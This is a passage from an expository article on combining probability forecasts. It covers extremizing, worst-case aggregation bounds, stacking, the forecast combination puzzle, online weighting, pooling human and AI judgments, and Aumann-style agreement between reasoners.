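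Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and both report 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 if their evidence is the same, 0.89 if half of it overlaps and 0.99 if none does. If each sees only 10% of the evidence, with no overlap, and still reports 0.8, the formula gives 0.96. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters see and how much of it they share.

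Satopää and colleagues also prove that, in this model, the average probit score more likely than not needs extremizing, unless everyone uses the same information. Extremizing can still make the forecast worse on a particular question.

With enough forecasters, the reports on a single event contain some information about δ and λ. Better-informed forecasts tend to be further from 1/2, and forecasters who share most of their evidence tend to give similar numbers. One can therefore estimate δ and λ by choosing the values that make the observed reports most likely.

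*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* tests this on data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The test used 44 "superforecasters", chosen from the top 1% of the previous year's participants, and 123 questions about world events, with an average of 24 forecasts per question. For each question, the rules used only that question's forecasts.

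| Rule | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting the share of events that happened | 0.152 |
| Average probability | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 |
| Average probit score | 0.128 |
| Partial-information rule | 0.123 |

The partial-information rule improved on the constant forecast by 0.029, compared with 0.020 for the plain average. It was better calibrated than the other rules and better at separating events that happened from those that did not. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since there were only 123 questions and 23 of the events (19%) happened. The model's prior of 1/2 also fits poorly with that rate. Because of this prior, the rule lowers a typical forecast of 0.3, even though 0.3 is above 19%.

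Other results from the project fit the model's account of overlap. Extremizing generally improved averaged forecasts, but the averages of superforecaster teams needed little or none. Satopää and colleagues explain that superforecasters were well informed and worked together, so each forecast already reflected most of the team's evidence. Forecasts by people who rated their own expertise highly also needed less extremizing.

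### How much of the possible improvement can a rule guarantee?

The partial-information rule depends on its model being roughly right. Another approach is to choose a broad class of information structures and look for the rule that does best in the worst of them. Neyman and Roughgarden score a rule by its *performance ratio*:

(reduction in squared error from the rule) / (reduction from the pooled-information forecast),

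where both reductions are relative to always forecasting the prior. A rule that matches the prior scores 0, and a rule that matches the pooled-information forecast scores 1.

The XOR example shows that no guarantee above 0 holds for all structures, so some restriction is necessary. The obvious one is to assume that the signals are substitutes, in the weak sense that a signal never adds more when others are already known. With k experts, following a randomly chosen one then guarantees a ratio of 1/k, because the experts' separate values add up to at least the value of all their signals together.

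No rule can guarantee more under this condition. Suppose two experts are forecasting the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a coin flip they both see determines what they learn. If it lands heads, both learn the answer. If it lands tails, each gets one of two random bits whose XOR is the answer. Each expert alone knows the answer half the time, and their signals together always reveal it, so the second signal adds exactly as much as the first and the condition holds. But on tails both experts report 1/2, and nobody who sees only the reports can recover the answer. The condition limits only average returns, so it can hold even when the signals are pure complements in half the cases.

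Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stricter condition, *projective substitutes*. Take any two groups of experts, A and B, and ask how well A can predict B's forecast. The condition requires that if one more signal becomes known to both groups, A's expected squared error in predicting B's forecast does not increase. In symbols, let Y_B be B's forecast and Y_{B→A} be A's best prediction of it. Then for every A, B and expert i,

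E[(Y_B − Y_{B→A})²] ≥ E[(Y_{B∪i} − Y_{B∪i→A∪i})²].

For two experts, the most important consequence is that each can predict the pooled-information forecast at least as well as they can predict the other's report. In the XOR structure, each expert knows that the other will report 1/2 but has no idea what the pooled-information forecast will be, so the condition fails. The condition holds for two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, where each expert predicts the other's report with an expected squared error of 0.078 and the pooled-information forecast with an expected squared error of 0.042.

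Under projective substitutes, the guaranteed ratios are:

| Number of experts | Random expert | Average | Best possible without the prior | Extremized average, prior known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | at most 0.556 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | at most 0.360 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | at most 0.265 | 0.314 |

The proof for the average starts from the identity relating a crowd's error to its members' disagreement, with the pooled-information forecast in place of the truth. If the experts often disagree, averaging removes much of their error. If they rarely disagree, each can predict the other's report well. The condition then implies that each can predict the pooled-information forecast at least as well, so the individual reports are already fairly accurate. The worst mixture of these two cases gives the guarantee, which for two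 experts is (3 + √7)/8, or about 0.706.

When the prior is known, extremizing by a factor of 2(√7 − 2), or about 1.29, raises the guarantee for two experts to 0.760. With a prior of 1/2, this turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.89, which is between the 0.8 appropriate for identical evidence and the 0.94 appropriate for independent evidence. The factor rises with the number of experts but never exceeds √3, or about 1.73, because a larger one would hurt the forecast too much when the experts share their evidence. In every row of the table, the extremized average guarantees more than any rule could without knowing the prior.

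Both figures for two experts are the best possible. Neyman and Roughgarden prove this with pairs of structures that look identical to the aggregator but have opposite answers when the experts disagree. The 0.760 figure would remain the best possible even if the aggregator knew how each expert's signals translate into forecasts and how often each combination of signals occurs.

The guarantees fall as experts are added because more experts can know more between them, which makes the standard harder to meet. The guarantees are minimums, and the usual result can be much better. In the example with the 80% signals, the plain average achieves a ratio of 0.90. However, the table is less reassuring for someone with reason to suspect complements, because the reports alone cannot show that the condition holds.

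### Regret when the evidence is independent but the prior is unknown

Arieli and colleagues instead measure a rule by its *regret*, the largest amount by which its expected squared error can exceed that of the pooled-information forecast across all structures in a chosen class. If the class is unrestricted, the lowest possible regret is 0.25, as in the XOR example, so no rule has lower regret than always answering 1/2.

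The result is very different for two experts with conditionally independent signals. Someone who knew the prior could then calculate the pooled-information forecast exactly, so the only difficulty is that the prior is unknown. The plain average has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. This occurs when one expert knows nothing and reports 1/2, while the other knows the outcome and reports 0 or 1. The average is then always off by 1/4, which gives a squared error of (1/4)² = 0.0625.

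No rule can have a regret below (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. The proof uses two situations. In one, the prior is about 0.191 and each expert reports either 0 or 0.5. In the other, the prior is about 0.809 and each reports either 0.5 or 1. When both report 0.5, the right answer is 0.809 in the first situation, because each has found evidence for the event, and 0.191 in the second, because each has found evidence against it. Someone who doesn't know the prior can do no better than 0.5, which is off by 0.309 in both situations. Both experts report 0.5 in about 23.6% of cases, so the regret is about 0.236 × 0.309², or 0.0225.

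Arieli and colleagues came close to this bound by using the average of the two reports as a guess at the prior and applying the formula for independent evidence. This rule has a regret of 0.0260, and adjusting the guess slightly lowers this to 0.0250. Guo and colleagues treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses a rule and an opponent chooses the structure that is worst for it. Their solution has a regret of 0.0226, but it is a computed table of answers with no simple formula.

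*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* shows that the log-odds pool does just as well. With a weight of 0.5168 on each report, its regret is 0.022599, which leaves almost no room for improvement. A weight of 0.5 would average the log-odds, so this rule barely extremizes, turning two reports of 0.8 into 0.81. This caution makes sense when the prior is unknown, because two separate reports of 0.8 imply more than 0.8 if the prior is below 0.8 and less if it is above.

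The problem remains even with a large crowd of experts. Suppose a quarter of a very large crowd reports 0.25 and the rest report 0.75, all with conditionally independent signals. If the prior is 0.5 and every signal is right 75% of the time, this pattern means that the event will happen. But if the prior is 0.7, and 96% of experts report 0.75 when the event will happen and 75% do when it won't, the same pattern means that it won't happen. By linking many information structures of this kind, Arieli and colleagues prove that the lowest possible regret approaches 0.25 as the crowd grows.

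This happens because the benchmark improves as the crowd grows, while someone who sees only the reports may learn nothing. The proof has little bearing on ordinary panels, though, because its lower bound of 1/4 − 3√(log n / n) is negative for fewer than about a thousand experts, assuming natural logarithms. The proof also depends entirely on the prior being unknown, since anyone who knew the prior could work out the answer.

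### Regret when a hidden condition links the experts

The assumption that signals are independent given the outcome is often unrealistic. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* considers a clinician who combines an AI risk score with a specialist's judgment. Each patient belongs to a low-risk or a high-risk group, and the two forecasts are independent given the group. The outcome is uncertain in both groups, and the clinician does not know how often the bad outcome occurs in either. The earlier "known states" setting is the special case in which these rates are 0 and 1.

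Suppose one source reports a patient's risk of a bad outcome as 1/6 and the other reports it as 5/6. In one hospital, the outcome never happens to low-risk patients and happens to 5/6 of high-risk patients. Only high-risk patients get a report of 5/6 there, so this patient must be high-risk and the right answer is 5/6. In another hospital, the outcome happens to 1/6 of low-risk patients and all high-risk patients. Only low-risk patients get a report of 1/6 there, so the right answer is 1/6. A clinician who can't tell which hospital the reports came from has to compromise. The paper uses these two cases to prove that no rule can have a regret below 0.0234, slightly above the earlier bound of 0.0225.

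With a weight of 0.585 on each report, the log-odds pool has a regret of 0.0255 here. Rules designed for known states do worse when the rates are unknown:

| Rule | Regret, known states | Regret, unknown states |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average report as the guessed prior | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| The same with an adjusted guess | 0.0250 | 0.0303 |
| Log-odds pool, weight chosen for each setting | 0.0226 | 0.0255 |
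| Lower bound for any rule | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

The regret of 0.0255 and the guaranteed ratio of 0.706 apply to different classes of structures, so they can be compared only roughly. For a yes-or-no event, forecasts can improve on the prior by at most 0.25, so a ratio of 0.706 limits the excess error to 0.294 × 0.25, or about 0.074. This limit is looser than the regret of 0.0255 because projective substitutes allow the experts' evidence to overlap in many more ways.

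Guo and colleagues argue that regret is a better criterion than a ratio because it is sensitive to a wider range of structures. However, the ratio they tested divides a rule's error by the error of the pooled-information forecast, so it becomes enormous when the pooled-information forecast's error is close to zero. Neyman and Roughgarden use a ratio of improvements instead, so the test does not count directly against their measure.

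### When one expert knows strictly more

Suppose one expert sees everything the other sees and more, as when a specialist has a general practitioner's notes plus a scan. The forecast based on their pooled information is then the specialist's forecast. Pooling becomes difficult when nobody knows which expert is better informed.

Following the more confident expert can be worse than averaging. Suppose the general practitioner reports 0.2, and the scan then either rules the disease out or raises the specialist's forecast to 0.7. When the reports are 0.2 and 0.7, the 0.2 is closer to certainty, but it comes from the person who knows less. Arieli and colleagues use an example like this to show that the regret of following the more extreme report is at least 0.0714, compared with 0.0625 for the plain average.

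Their best rule favors confident reports less strongly. It weights each report x in proportion to its precision, 1/(x(1 − x)), which is lowest at x = 1/2 and rises as x approaches 0 or 1. Reports of 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.82, compared with a plain average of 0.75. If the reports are more than 0.4 apart, the rule instead uses the square roots of the precisions as weights, which makes the weights more equal. Its regret is exactly (5√5 − 11)/8, the lowest any rule can achieve.

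This matches the 0.0225 lower bound for conditionally independent experts, and both proofs lead to the same calculation. The hard case here is when the two reports are about 0.19 and 0.81. Either could come from the better-informed expert, so the best compromise is 0.5, which is again off by 0.31 in about 24% of cases. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* shows that the precision rule keeps its guarantee when the states are unknown, because the target is still one of the two reports.

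The regret falls to zero if the aggregator knows each expert's *distribution of forecasts*, meaning how often the expert gives each probability. The better-informed expert's forecasts are more spread out, so the aggregator can compare the distributions to tell which expert to follow. Knowing the distributions also brings the regret to zero when signals are conditionally independent and the states are known, because a calibrated expert's forecasts average out to the prior, the only other information the aggregator needs.

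A long enough archive of old forecasts would provide these distributions even without recorded outcomes. But the archive does not show which of the two situations applies, and choosing the wrong one would reintroduce the errors. The archive helps less with unknown states, where no rule can get below 0.0225 and a version of the log-odds pool reaches 0.0228. It does not help in the unrestricted case, as the XOR example shows.

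### Asking one more question

All these bounds apply to rules that use only the experts' forecasts of the outcome. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, show how much can change if the aggregator also asks an expert to predict another expert's report, much as Palley and Soll do with crowds. They consider a quantity that is the sum of several independent signals, each with mean 0. Each expert sees one private signal and one signal common to all the experts.

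Suppose three experts report 5, 1 and 3, and each report is the sum of a private signal and a common signal that all three see. When asked to predict the second expert's report, the first expert answers 2. The second expert's private signal is 0 on average, so this prediction must equal the common signal. The private signals are therefore 3, −1 and 1, and the total is 2 + 3 − 1 + 1 = 5. Adding the three reports would give 9, because that counts the common signal three times.

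The extra question matters more in larger groups. If all the signals are equally variable and normally distributed, even someone who knows this structure but sees only n reports can achieve at most 4n/(n + 1)² of the possible improvement over the prior. This limit is about 33% for ten experts and 4% for a hundred, and one extra answer raises it to 100% in both cases.

In the general version, every group of experts may have its own shared signal. Frongillo and colleagues prove that n well-chosen questions can recover the total exactly. With only d questions, the aggregator can guarantee at most a fraction d/n of the possible improvement. Some questions require an expert to reason about what others believe about others, which people may find hard. With enough such questions, though, the error is small if experts can reason about somewhat more than √n of their colleagues, through chains of similar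 length.

A simpler approach uses these predictions to weight the forecasters. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* derives the weights from what each forecaster expects the others to say, then extremizes the weighted forecast. This method outperformed existing ones without using any record of past accuracy. Frongillo and colleagues prove exact recovery under stricter assumptions, namely that the signals are independent and combine by simple addition, and that the experts know the prior distribution.

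## Can past results teach us how to weight predictors?

A record of past cases with known outcomes can replace assumptions about how much the predictors' evidence overlaps. For the two independent 80% signals, the best extremizing factor was 1.47. Someone who knew nothing about the signals could find almost the same correction with a linear regression of past outcomes on the two reports. With enough cases, the regression would give each report a weight of about 0.74 and add a constant of about −0.24, which turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.94. If both predictors had always seen the same signal, the regression would leave 0.8 unchanged.

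### How stacking works

*Stacking* applies this idea to any set of predictors and any method of combining them. Wolpert, in *Stacked Generalization* (1992), trains a second model whose inputs are the predictions of the first models. With 1,000 labelled cases, a typical version goes as follows:

1. Split the cases into ten groups, or *folds*, of 100.
2. Set one fold aside, train every base model on the other 900 cases, and record its predictions for the 100 it has not seen. Do this for each fold in turn.
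3. Each case now has an *out-of-fold* prediction from every base model, alongside its known outcome. Train the combining model on this table.
4. Retrain the base models on all 1,000 cases.
5. For a new case, give the retrained models' predictions to the combining model.

The folds are needed because a base model can be much more accurate on the cases it was trained on than on new ones. Suppose every patient's true risk is either 0.2 or 0.8. One model predicts the true risk, for a squared error of 0.16. Another finds the most similar patient in its records and predicts that patient's outcome, 0 or 1. On its training cases, the most similar record is the patient's own, so the model is always right, and a combining model fitted to those predictions would give it all the weight. On new patients it is wrong 32% of the time, for a squared error of 0.32, which is worse than always answering 1/2.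 When the combining model is fitted to out-of-fold predictions instead, it gives the memorizing model no weight.

The same thing happens with less extreme models. In *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023) consider a sequence of regressions, each containing all the terms of the one before. Fitting the weights to in-sample predictions always puts all the weight on the most complex regression.

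A physician's forecasts don't need folds if the physician recorded them before learning the outcomes. Language models need to be tested on questions that resolved after their training data ended, as in Douven's study, because the training data may otherwise include the answers.

Wolpert described the choice of base models and combining model as "black art", and the choice can matter a lot. In the earlier example where the event happens only if exactly one of two signals is high, a single report has a squared error of 0.213. A linear combination of both reports lowers this to 0.179. A combining model that records how often the event followed each pair of reports would reduce it to 0, but it needs enough past cases for every combination of reports, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of predictors.

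### Should weights be negative?

The statistician Leo Breiman developed a practical version of stacking for regression in 1996. Chen and colleagues recount that he fitted a weighted sum of the models' predictions and got the best results by forbidding negative weights. The stacked model then usually had a lower error than the best single model. The weights added up to about 1, although he did not require them to.

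Negative weights can turn a small difference between predictions into a large difference in the combined forecast. Suppose a regression gives one model a weight of 5 and a similar model a weight of −4. Predictions of 0.62 and 0.60 combine to 0.70, but predictions of 0.60 and 0.62 combine to 0.52. Weights that are non-negative and sum to 1 prevent this by keeping the combined forecast between the lowest and highest predictions.

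This restriction suits Breiman's models, which were trained on the same data, better than predictors with separate evidence. The correct weights for the two independent 80% signals sum to 1.47. Negative weights can also be correct. In the earlier crowd of ten, whose members had all read the same published estimate, the best combination gives the average report a weight of 20/11 and the published estimate a weight of −9/11, because the average counts the published estimate too heavily.

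Chen and colleagues prove that, for their sequence of regressions, a variant of stacking has a lower expected error than the best single model chosen by standard criteria, provided that each regression adds at least three terms to the one before. The gain is largest when the data are noisy, because the weights also shrink the predictions, which reduces the effect of chance patterns. The proof does not cover models given different features.

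### What the super learner guarantees

A more general guarantee comes from van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*. Their method is stacking with a combining model chosen from a specified family, such as all weighted sums with bounded weights. Let the excess error be the average squared distance from the best forecast that anyone could make with all the features. With n cases and V folds, they show that for any δ > 0,

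expected excess error ≤ (1 + δ) × (excess error of the best combination in the family) + C(δ) · V log n / n,

where C(δ) is a constant that does not depend on n. The last term shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, so with enough data the super learner does about as well as someone who knew the best combination in advance. If the family includes simply copying each base model, it also does about as well as the best of them.

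The guarantee compares the super learner with other combinations of the same predictions. If those predictions leave out important information, even the best combination may be far from the pooled-information forecast, and more data will not bring it closer.

The theorem also assumes that outcomes are bounded and that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution. A hospital that buys a new scanner or updates its AI model may therefore need new weights. Missing outcomes are another problem. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients who looked ill enough to test, the weights will suit those patients and may be wrong for the rest.

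### Stacking and Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging also learns weights from data, but it weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, which is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability it gave to the observed outcomes. Stacking of predictive distributions instead picks the weights that make the combined forecast assign the highest average log probability to held-out outcomes.

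Suppose one model always gives an event a probability of 0.4, another always gives it 0.9, and the event happens 60% of the time. Neither model is correct, but the first is closer. After 100 cases with 60 events, the odds in the first model's favor are about ten billion to one, so Bayesian model averaging forecasts 0.4. Stacking gives the first model a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so it forecasts 0.6.

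Bayesian model averaging is the right method if one of the models is true and the only question is which, but predictors with different features don't fit that description. A physician and an AI model may each be calibrated and have useful evidence, yet as cases accumulate, model averaging gives nearly all the weight to whichever has the better record. Stacking can give weight to both. However, each method produces a linear pool whose weights sum to 1, so neither can turn two reports of 0.8 into 0.94.

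### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have fitted weights to past forecasts since the 1960s, often with disappointing results. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, concludes that a simple average often beats more complicated weighting schemes. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they compared many schemes and found that the best were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data.

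The usual explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased because they differ from the best weights no matter how much data there is. Fitted weights are right on average but vary with the cases in the record. If the best weights are close to equal, the bias adds less error than the variance.

Suppose two predictors make independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and variances of 4 and 5. The best weights are 5/9 and 4/9, which give a squared error of 2.222. Equal weights give 2.250, so perfect knowledge of the best weights would improve the forecast by only about 1%. If someone instead fits weights that sum to 1 by least squares, the expected extra error is

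(best squared error) × (N − 1)/(n − N),

for N predictors and n past cases. The table shows the resulting squared error for these two predictors, and for ten predictors of which five have an error variance of 4 and five have 5.

| Weights | Two predictors | Ten predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2.222 | 0.444 |
| Equal | 2.250 | 0.450 |
| Fitted to 22 cases | 2.333 | 0.778 |
| Fitted to 82 cases | 2.250 | 0.500 |
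| Fitted to 202 cases | 2.233 | 0.465 |
| Fitted to 730 cases | 2.225 | 0.450 |

Fitted weights need 82 past cases to match the accuracy of equal weights when there are two predictors, and 730 when there are ten. Few economic forecasters have 730 comparable cases. But if two predictors had error variances of 1 and 9, three past cases would be enough for fitted weights to do better on average. The puzzle therefore arises mostly when predictors are of similar quality.

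Estimating fewer parameters can reduce the variance. *Forecast combinations* reports that weights based only on each forecaster's past accuracy have done better than weights that also account for correlations between errors, because those correlations are hard to estimate. For predictors with separate evidence, a natural compromise is to keep the weights equal and fit only an extremizing factor.

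Estimation error may be only part of the explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that uncertainty in the component models can easily hide even large differences due to the weights, so standard tests cannot detect them. Moderate mistakes in the weights also raise the squared error only slightly, because it is nearly flat around the best weights. On this view, many studies that found no benefit from fitted weights could not have detected one. Changing conditions also favor the simple average, because weights fitted to one period may be wrong for the next.

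Learned weights can do well when there is enough data. The M4 forecasting competition included 100,000 time series, and its top three methods all learned from the whole collection instead of treating each series separately. The runner-up used 42 statistical features of each series to weight nine standard forecasting models.

### Updating the weights after every case

*Multiplicative weights* can start without the past cases that the methods above need, and it requires no assumptions about how cases arise. It gives all N predictors equal weight at first and uses their weighted average as the forecast. After each outcome, it multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the predictor's squared error on that case and η is the learning rate.

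For probabilities of yes-or-no events, η = 1/2 gives a simple guarantee. With this value, e^(−η(x − y)²) is a concave function of the forecast x, so its value at the weighted average forecast is at least the weighted average of its values at the individual forecasts. Multiplying these inequalities over all cases gives

e^(−L/2) ≥ (1/N) × (e^(−L₁/2) + … + e^(−L_N/2)),

where L is the method's total squared error and L₁ to L_N are the predictors' totals. The sum on the right is at least as large as its biggest term, which belongs to the best predictor. Taking logarithms,

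L ≤ L_best + 2 log N.

The regret against the best single predictor in hindsight is therefore at most 2 log N, however long the sequence is. With ten predictors, the bound is 4.6 in total, or less than 0.005 per case after 1,000 cases. It holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

The method protects well against relying on a bad predictor, but it may not pool information. In the earlier example, two independent signals are each right 80% of the time. After 1,000 cases, chance alone can easily put one predictor ahead by 10 in total squared error, which makes its weight about 150 times the other's. The combined forecast then nearly matches that predictor's, with a mean squared error close to 0.160, compared with 0.131 for a plain average and 0.118 for the pooled-information forecast. The update closely resembles Bayesian model averaging, where the weights concentrate for the same reason.

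A simple remedy is to include the plain average as a third predictor. The bound rises only to 2 log 3, or 2.2, while the average's advantage across 1,000 cases is about 29. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) recommend this in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that part of the puzzle comes from confusing two goals, matching the best single forecaster and improving on all of them, which call for different methods.

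### Combining human and model judgments

Learned weights helped Douven's crowd of language models, but it still did only slightly better than always answering 1/2. Human judgments cost more to collect than model forecasts, so which ones to collect also matters. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models scored each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. A predictor trained on past papers then combined these scores with human judgments of some of the aspects to forecast the average reviewer score. With three well-chosen human judgments, its mean absolute error was within 0.013 of its error with all ten.

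In their linear model, the value of asking about one aspect is

(weight of the unpredicted part in forecasting the outcome)² × (variance of the unpredicted part),

where the unpredicted part is whatever the AI scores cannot predict about the human judgment. If a model always scores novelty two points too high but otherwise agrees with people, asking a person adds nothing, because the regression can subtract the two points. If it gives every paper nearly the same score, a person may add a lot. A large disagreement between people and a model is therefore not in itself a reason to ask people.

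The accuracy figures are probably optimistic, because a language model extracted the human judgments on the ten aspects from written reviews, which are closely tied to the scores that the predictor had to forecast. The main result still held when Tan and colleagues took the judgments and the target score from different reviewers.

Correlations between experts can also reduce how many of them need to be consulted. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) considers a hospital that wants the majority view of five radiologists without asking all five about every X-ray. The method learns from successive cases how the radiologists' votes and an AI classifier's probabilities vary together. If two radiologists almost always agree, for example, one's vote largely predicts the other's. On two medical tasks and two sets of everyday images,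 the method needed fewer expert votes than the alternatives. But it predicts the experts' majority vote, so it would reproduce any mistake that most of them share. Correcting such mistakes requires outcomes from another source, such as a biopsy.

### What no combination can recover

When the features are split between predictors, even unlimited past cases may not be enough. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) gives a simple example. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables. Alice sees z₁, Bob sees z₂ − z₁, and both want to predict z₂. They could get z₂ exactly by adding their numbers.

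Alice's number is independent of z₂, so her best prediction is always 0. Bob's best prediction is half of what he sees, (z₂ − z₁)/2. His error is (z₂ + z₁)/2, which has an expected square of 1/2. Since Alice's prediction never changes, any function of the two predictions is a function of Bob's alone, and Bob has already used his number as well as possible. So no combining model, whether a weighted average or a neural network, can get the expected squared error below 1/2. Stacking would correctly show that Alice's predictions are worthless, even though someone with both her feature and Bob's would have no error.

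If Alice hears Bob's prediction before making her own, the problem disappears. Suppose z₁ is 1.2 and z₂ is 0.5. Bob sees −0.7 and predicts −0.35. Alice doubles this to recover −0.7, adds her 1.2 and gets 0.5. The order matters because Bob would learn nothing from hearing Alice's prediction of 0.

Collina and colleagues prove a matching lower bound with coin flips in place of normal variables. Alice sees a, which is 1 or −1 with equal chance. Bob sees a + b, where b is another such flip, and the target is b. The best forecasts from Alice's feature, from Bob's and from both are all linear, yet no function of the two separate forecasts matches the joint one. When Bob sees 2 or −2, he knows b. When he sees 0, which happens half the time, b could be either value and his squared error is 1. The smallest possible error is therefore 1/2. (The published proof has 1/4, a slip that does not affect the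 theorem.)

A single message is enough here, unlike in the XOR example, where hearing each other's forecasts would not help. But the combining model never sends a message. It receives finished predictions and has no features of its own. Wolpert's definition of stacking does allow the combining model to use original features too. Given z₁ along with Bob's prediction, it would learn to double the prediction and add z₁. In practice, this means letting Alice do the combining, which works as long as she can use Bob's predictions.

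With more features, one such step may not be enough. Kearns and colleagues study networks in which each model is a linear regression on one feature and the predictions of some earlier models. For any depth D, meaning the number of models on the longest path, they construct a case where the features together determine the answer but no model in any network of that depth has a squared error below 1/(D + 1). Ordinary stacking has depth 2, so its error in such a case is at least 1/3, no matter how many base models it uses. But as a chain that cycles through the features gets longer, its error approaches that of the best linear forecast from all the features.

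The number of predictions each model receives also matters. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each model receives a prediction from only one earlier model, no finite chain can guarantee matching that best linear forecast exactly once there are three or more features. The worst-case error falls only in proportion to 1/D, where D is the chain's depth, even if the designer knows the distribution of the data. If each model receives predictions from two earlier ones, a fixed network can match the forecast exactly for every distribution. For d features, the network's depth is proportional to d log d and its number of models to d², although the constant in the construction is very large. The result assumes that every model fits its weights to the true distribution. With a finite record, each added model would add weights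 to estimate.

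## If two reasoners come to agree, have they pooled what they know?

Under idealized assumptions, two reasoners who take turns stating and revising their forecasts quickly come to agree. But the forecast they agree on can still be far from the one they would make if they pooled all their information.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people, Alice and Bob, who start from a common prior and then observe different signals. If it is *common knowledge* that Alice gives an event probability p and that Bob gives it probability q, then p = q. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), points out that the theorem holds even if neither Alice nor Bob knows what kind of evidence the other's forecast is based on.

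The proof treats each signal as a group of possible situations that its recipient cannot tell apart. Let M be the smallest collection of situations that includes the true one and contains each of Alice's and Bob's groups either entirely or not at all. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout M. Since Alice's probability is common knowledge, it equals p in every one of her groups inside M. These groups make up M, so the event's probability given M is an average of values that all equal p, and is therefore p. The same argument with Bob's groups shows that this probability is also q, so p = q.

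Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) explain the result informally in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*: Alice and Bob cannot both be rational if each persistently believes they know more than the other.

The theorem does not specify how the forecasts become common knowledge. Announcing them once is not enough, because each person may revise their forecast after hearing the other's, and the announced forecasts would then be out of date.

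### Learning from a repeated forecast

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that Alice and Bob will reach exact agreement if they keep taking turns stating their current forecasts. Dawid and Mortera (2018), in *A Note on Prediction Markets*, say this takes at most K₁ + K₂ rounds, where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of different signals Alice and Bob might each have received.

Suppose a disease has nine equally common variants and an operation helps patients with variants 1, 5 and 9. Alice has a blood test that shows whether a patient's variant is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob has a scan that shows whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what the other's test can show but not its result. Their patient has variant 1.

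| Message | Chance that the operation helps | Variants still possible for someone who hears only the messages | Speaker's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice | 1/3 | 1–9 | 0.222 |
| 2. Bob | 1/4 | 1–8 | 0.167 |
| 3. Alice | 1/3 | 1–6 | 0.148 |
| 4. Bob | 1/4 | 1–4 | 0.139 |
| 5. Alice | 1/3 | 1–3 | 0.130 |
| 6. Bob | 1/3 | 1–3 | 0.130 |

Bob learns nothing from Alice's first message, since she would have said 1/3 whatever her test showed. Bob's 1/4 rules out variant 9, for which he would have said 1. Alice's second 1/3 rules out variants 7 and 8, because if her test had shown 7–9, she would now know that the variant was 7 or 8 and would have said 0. Bob's second 1/4 rules out variants 5 and 6, because with only those two left he would have said 1/2. Alice's third 1/3 rules out variant 4, so Bob moves to 1/3.

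Alice and Bob learn throughout the exchange, although they seem to ignore each other until that last message. Their final forecast of 1/3 is also the one they would reach by pooling their information, since the two test results together leave variants 1 to 3.

### Why agreement comes quickly

People who know a great deal have so many possible signals that K₁ + K₂ rounds could take longer than a lifetime. Aaronson proved that Alice and Bob need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their forecasts within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. Getting within 0.1 in 90% of cases therefore takes at most 1,000 messages. He had first conjectured that honest, rational people could still disagree because reaching agreement would take too many messages.

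The proof tracks expected squared error. When Alice states a forecast a, Bob's next forecast b uses all the information in a plus his own signal, so his expected squared error is lower than Alice's by exactly E[(b − a)²]. If the two forecasts differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this drop is more than δε². Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the number of such drops is limited. The last column of the table shows the error falling. For a yes-or-no event, squared error starts at 0.25 or less, so the same argument reduces the 1,000 messages to 250.

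The messages can also be short. In Aaronson's second protocol, Alice and Bob each say only whether their own forecast is well above, well below or close to what an outsider who had heard the conversation would believe. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but with a much larger constant. For N people who pass messages along a network, it is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two of them.

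Some exchanges do take almost 1/ε² messages. In Aaronson's example, Alice and Bob each hold a long list of bits, and each bit matters only in combination with its neighbors on the other person's list. Alice's first bit settles one disagreement but makes Bob's first bit relevant, which creates a new disagreement of the same size, and so on down the lists. A different protocol, in which both send several bits at once with increasing amounts of random noise, needs only two short messages. Taking turns stating forecasts is therefore not always the fastest way to reach agreement.

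Dawid and Mortera show that an outsider who has heard every forecast, and has no other evidence, should adopt the latest one. The next forecast must then equal the latest one on average. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies with 90%. Across all exchanges that start this way, Bob's next forecast must average 90%. Real arguments don't look like this, since few people who argue with a friend expect to move them that far.

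### Agreement without pooling

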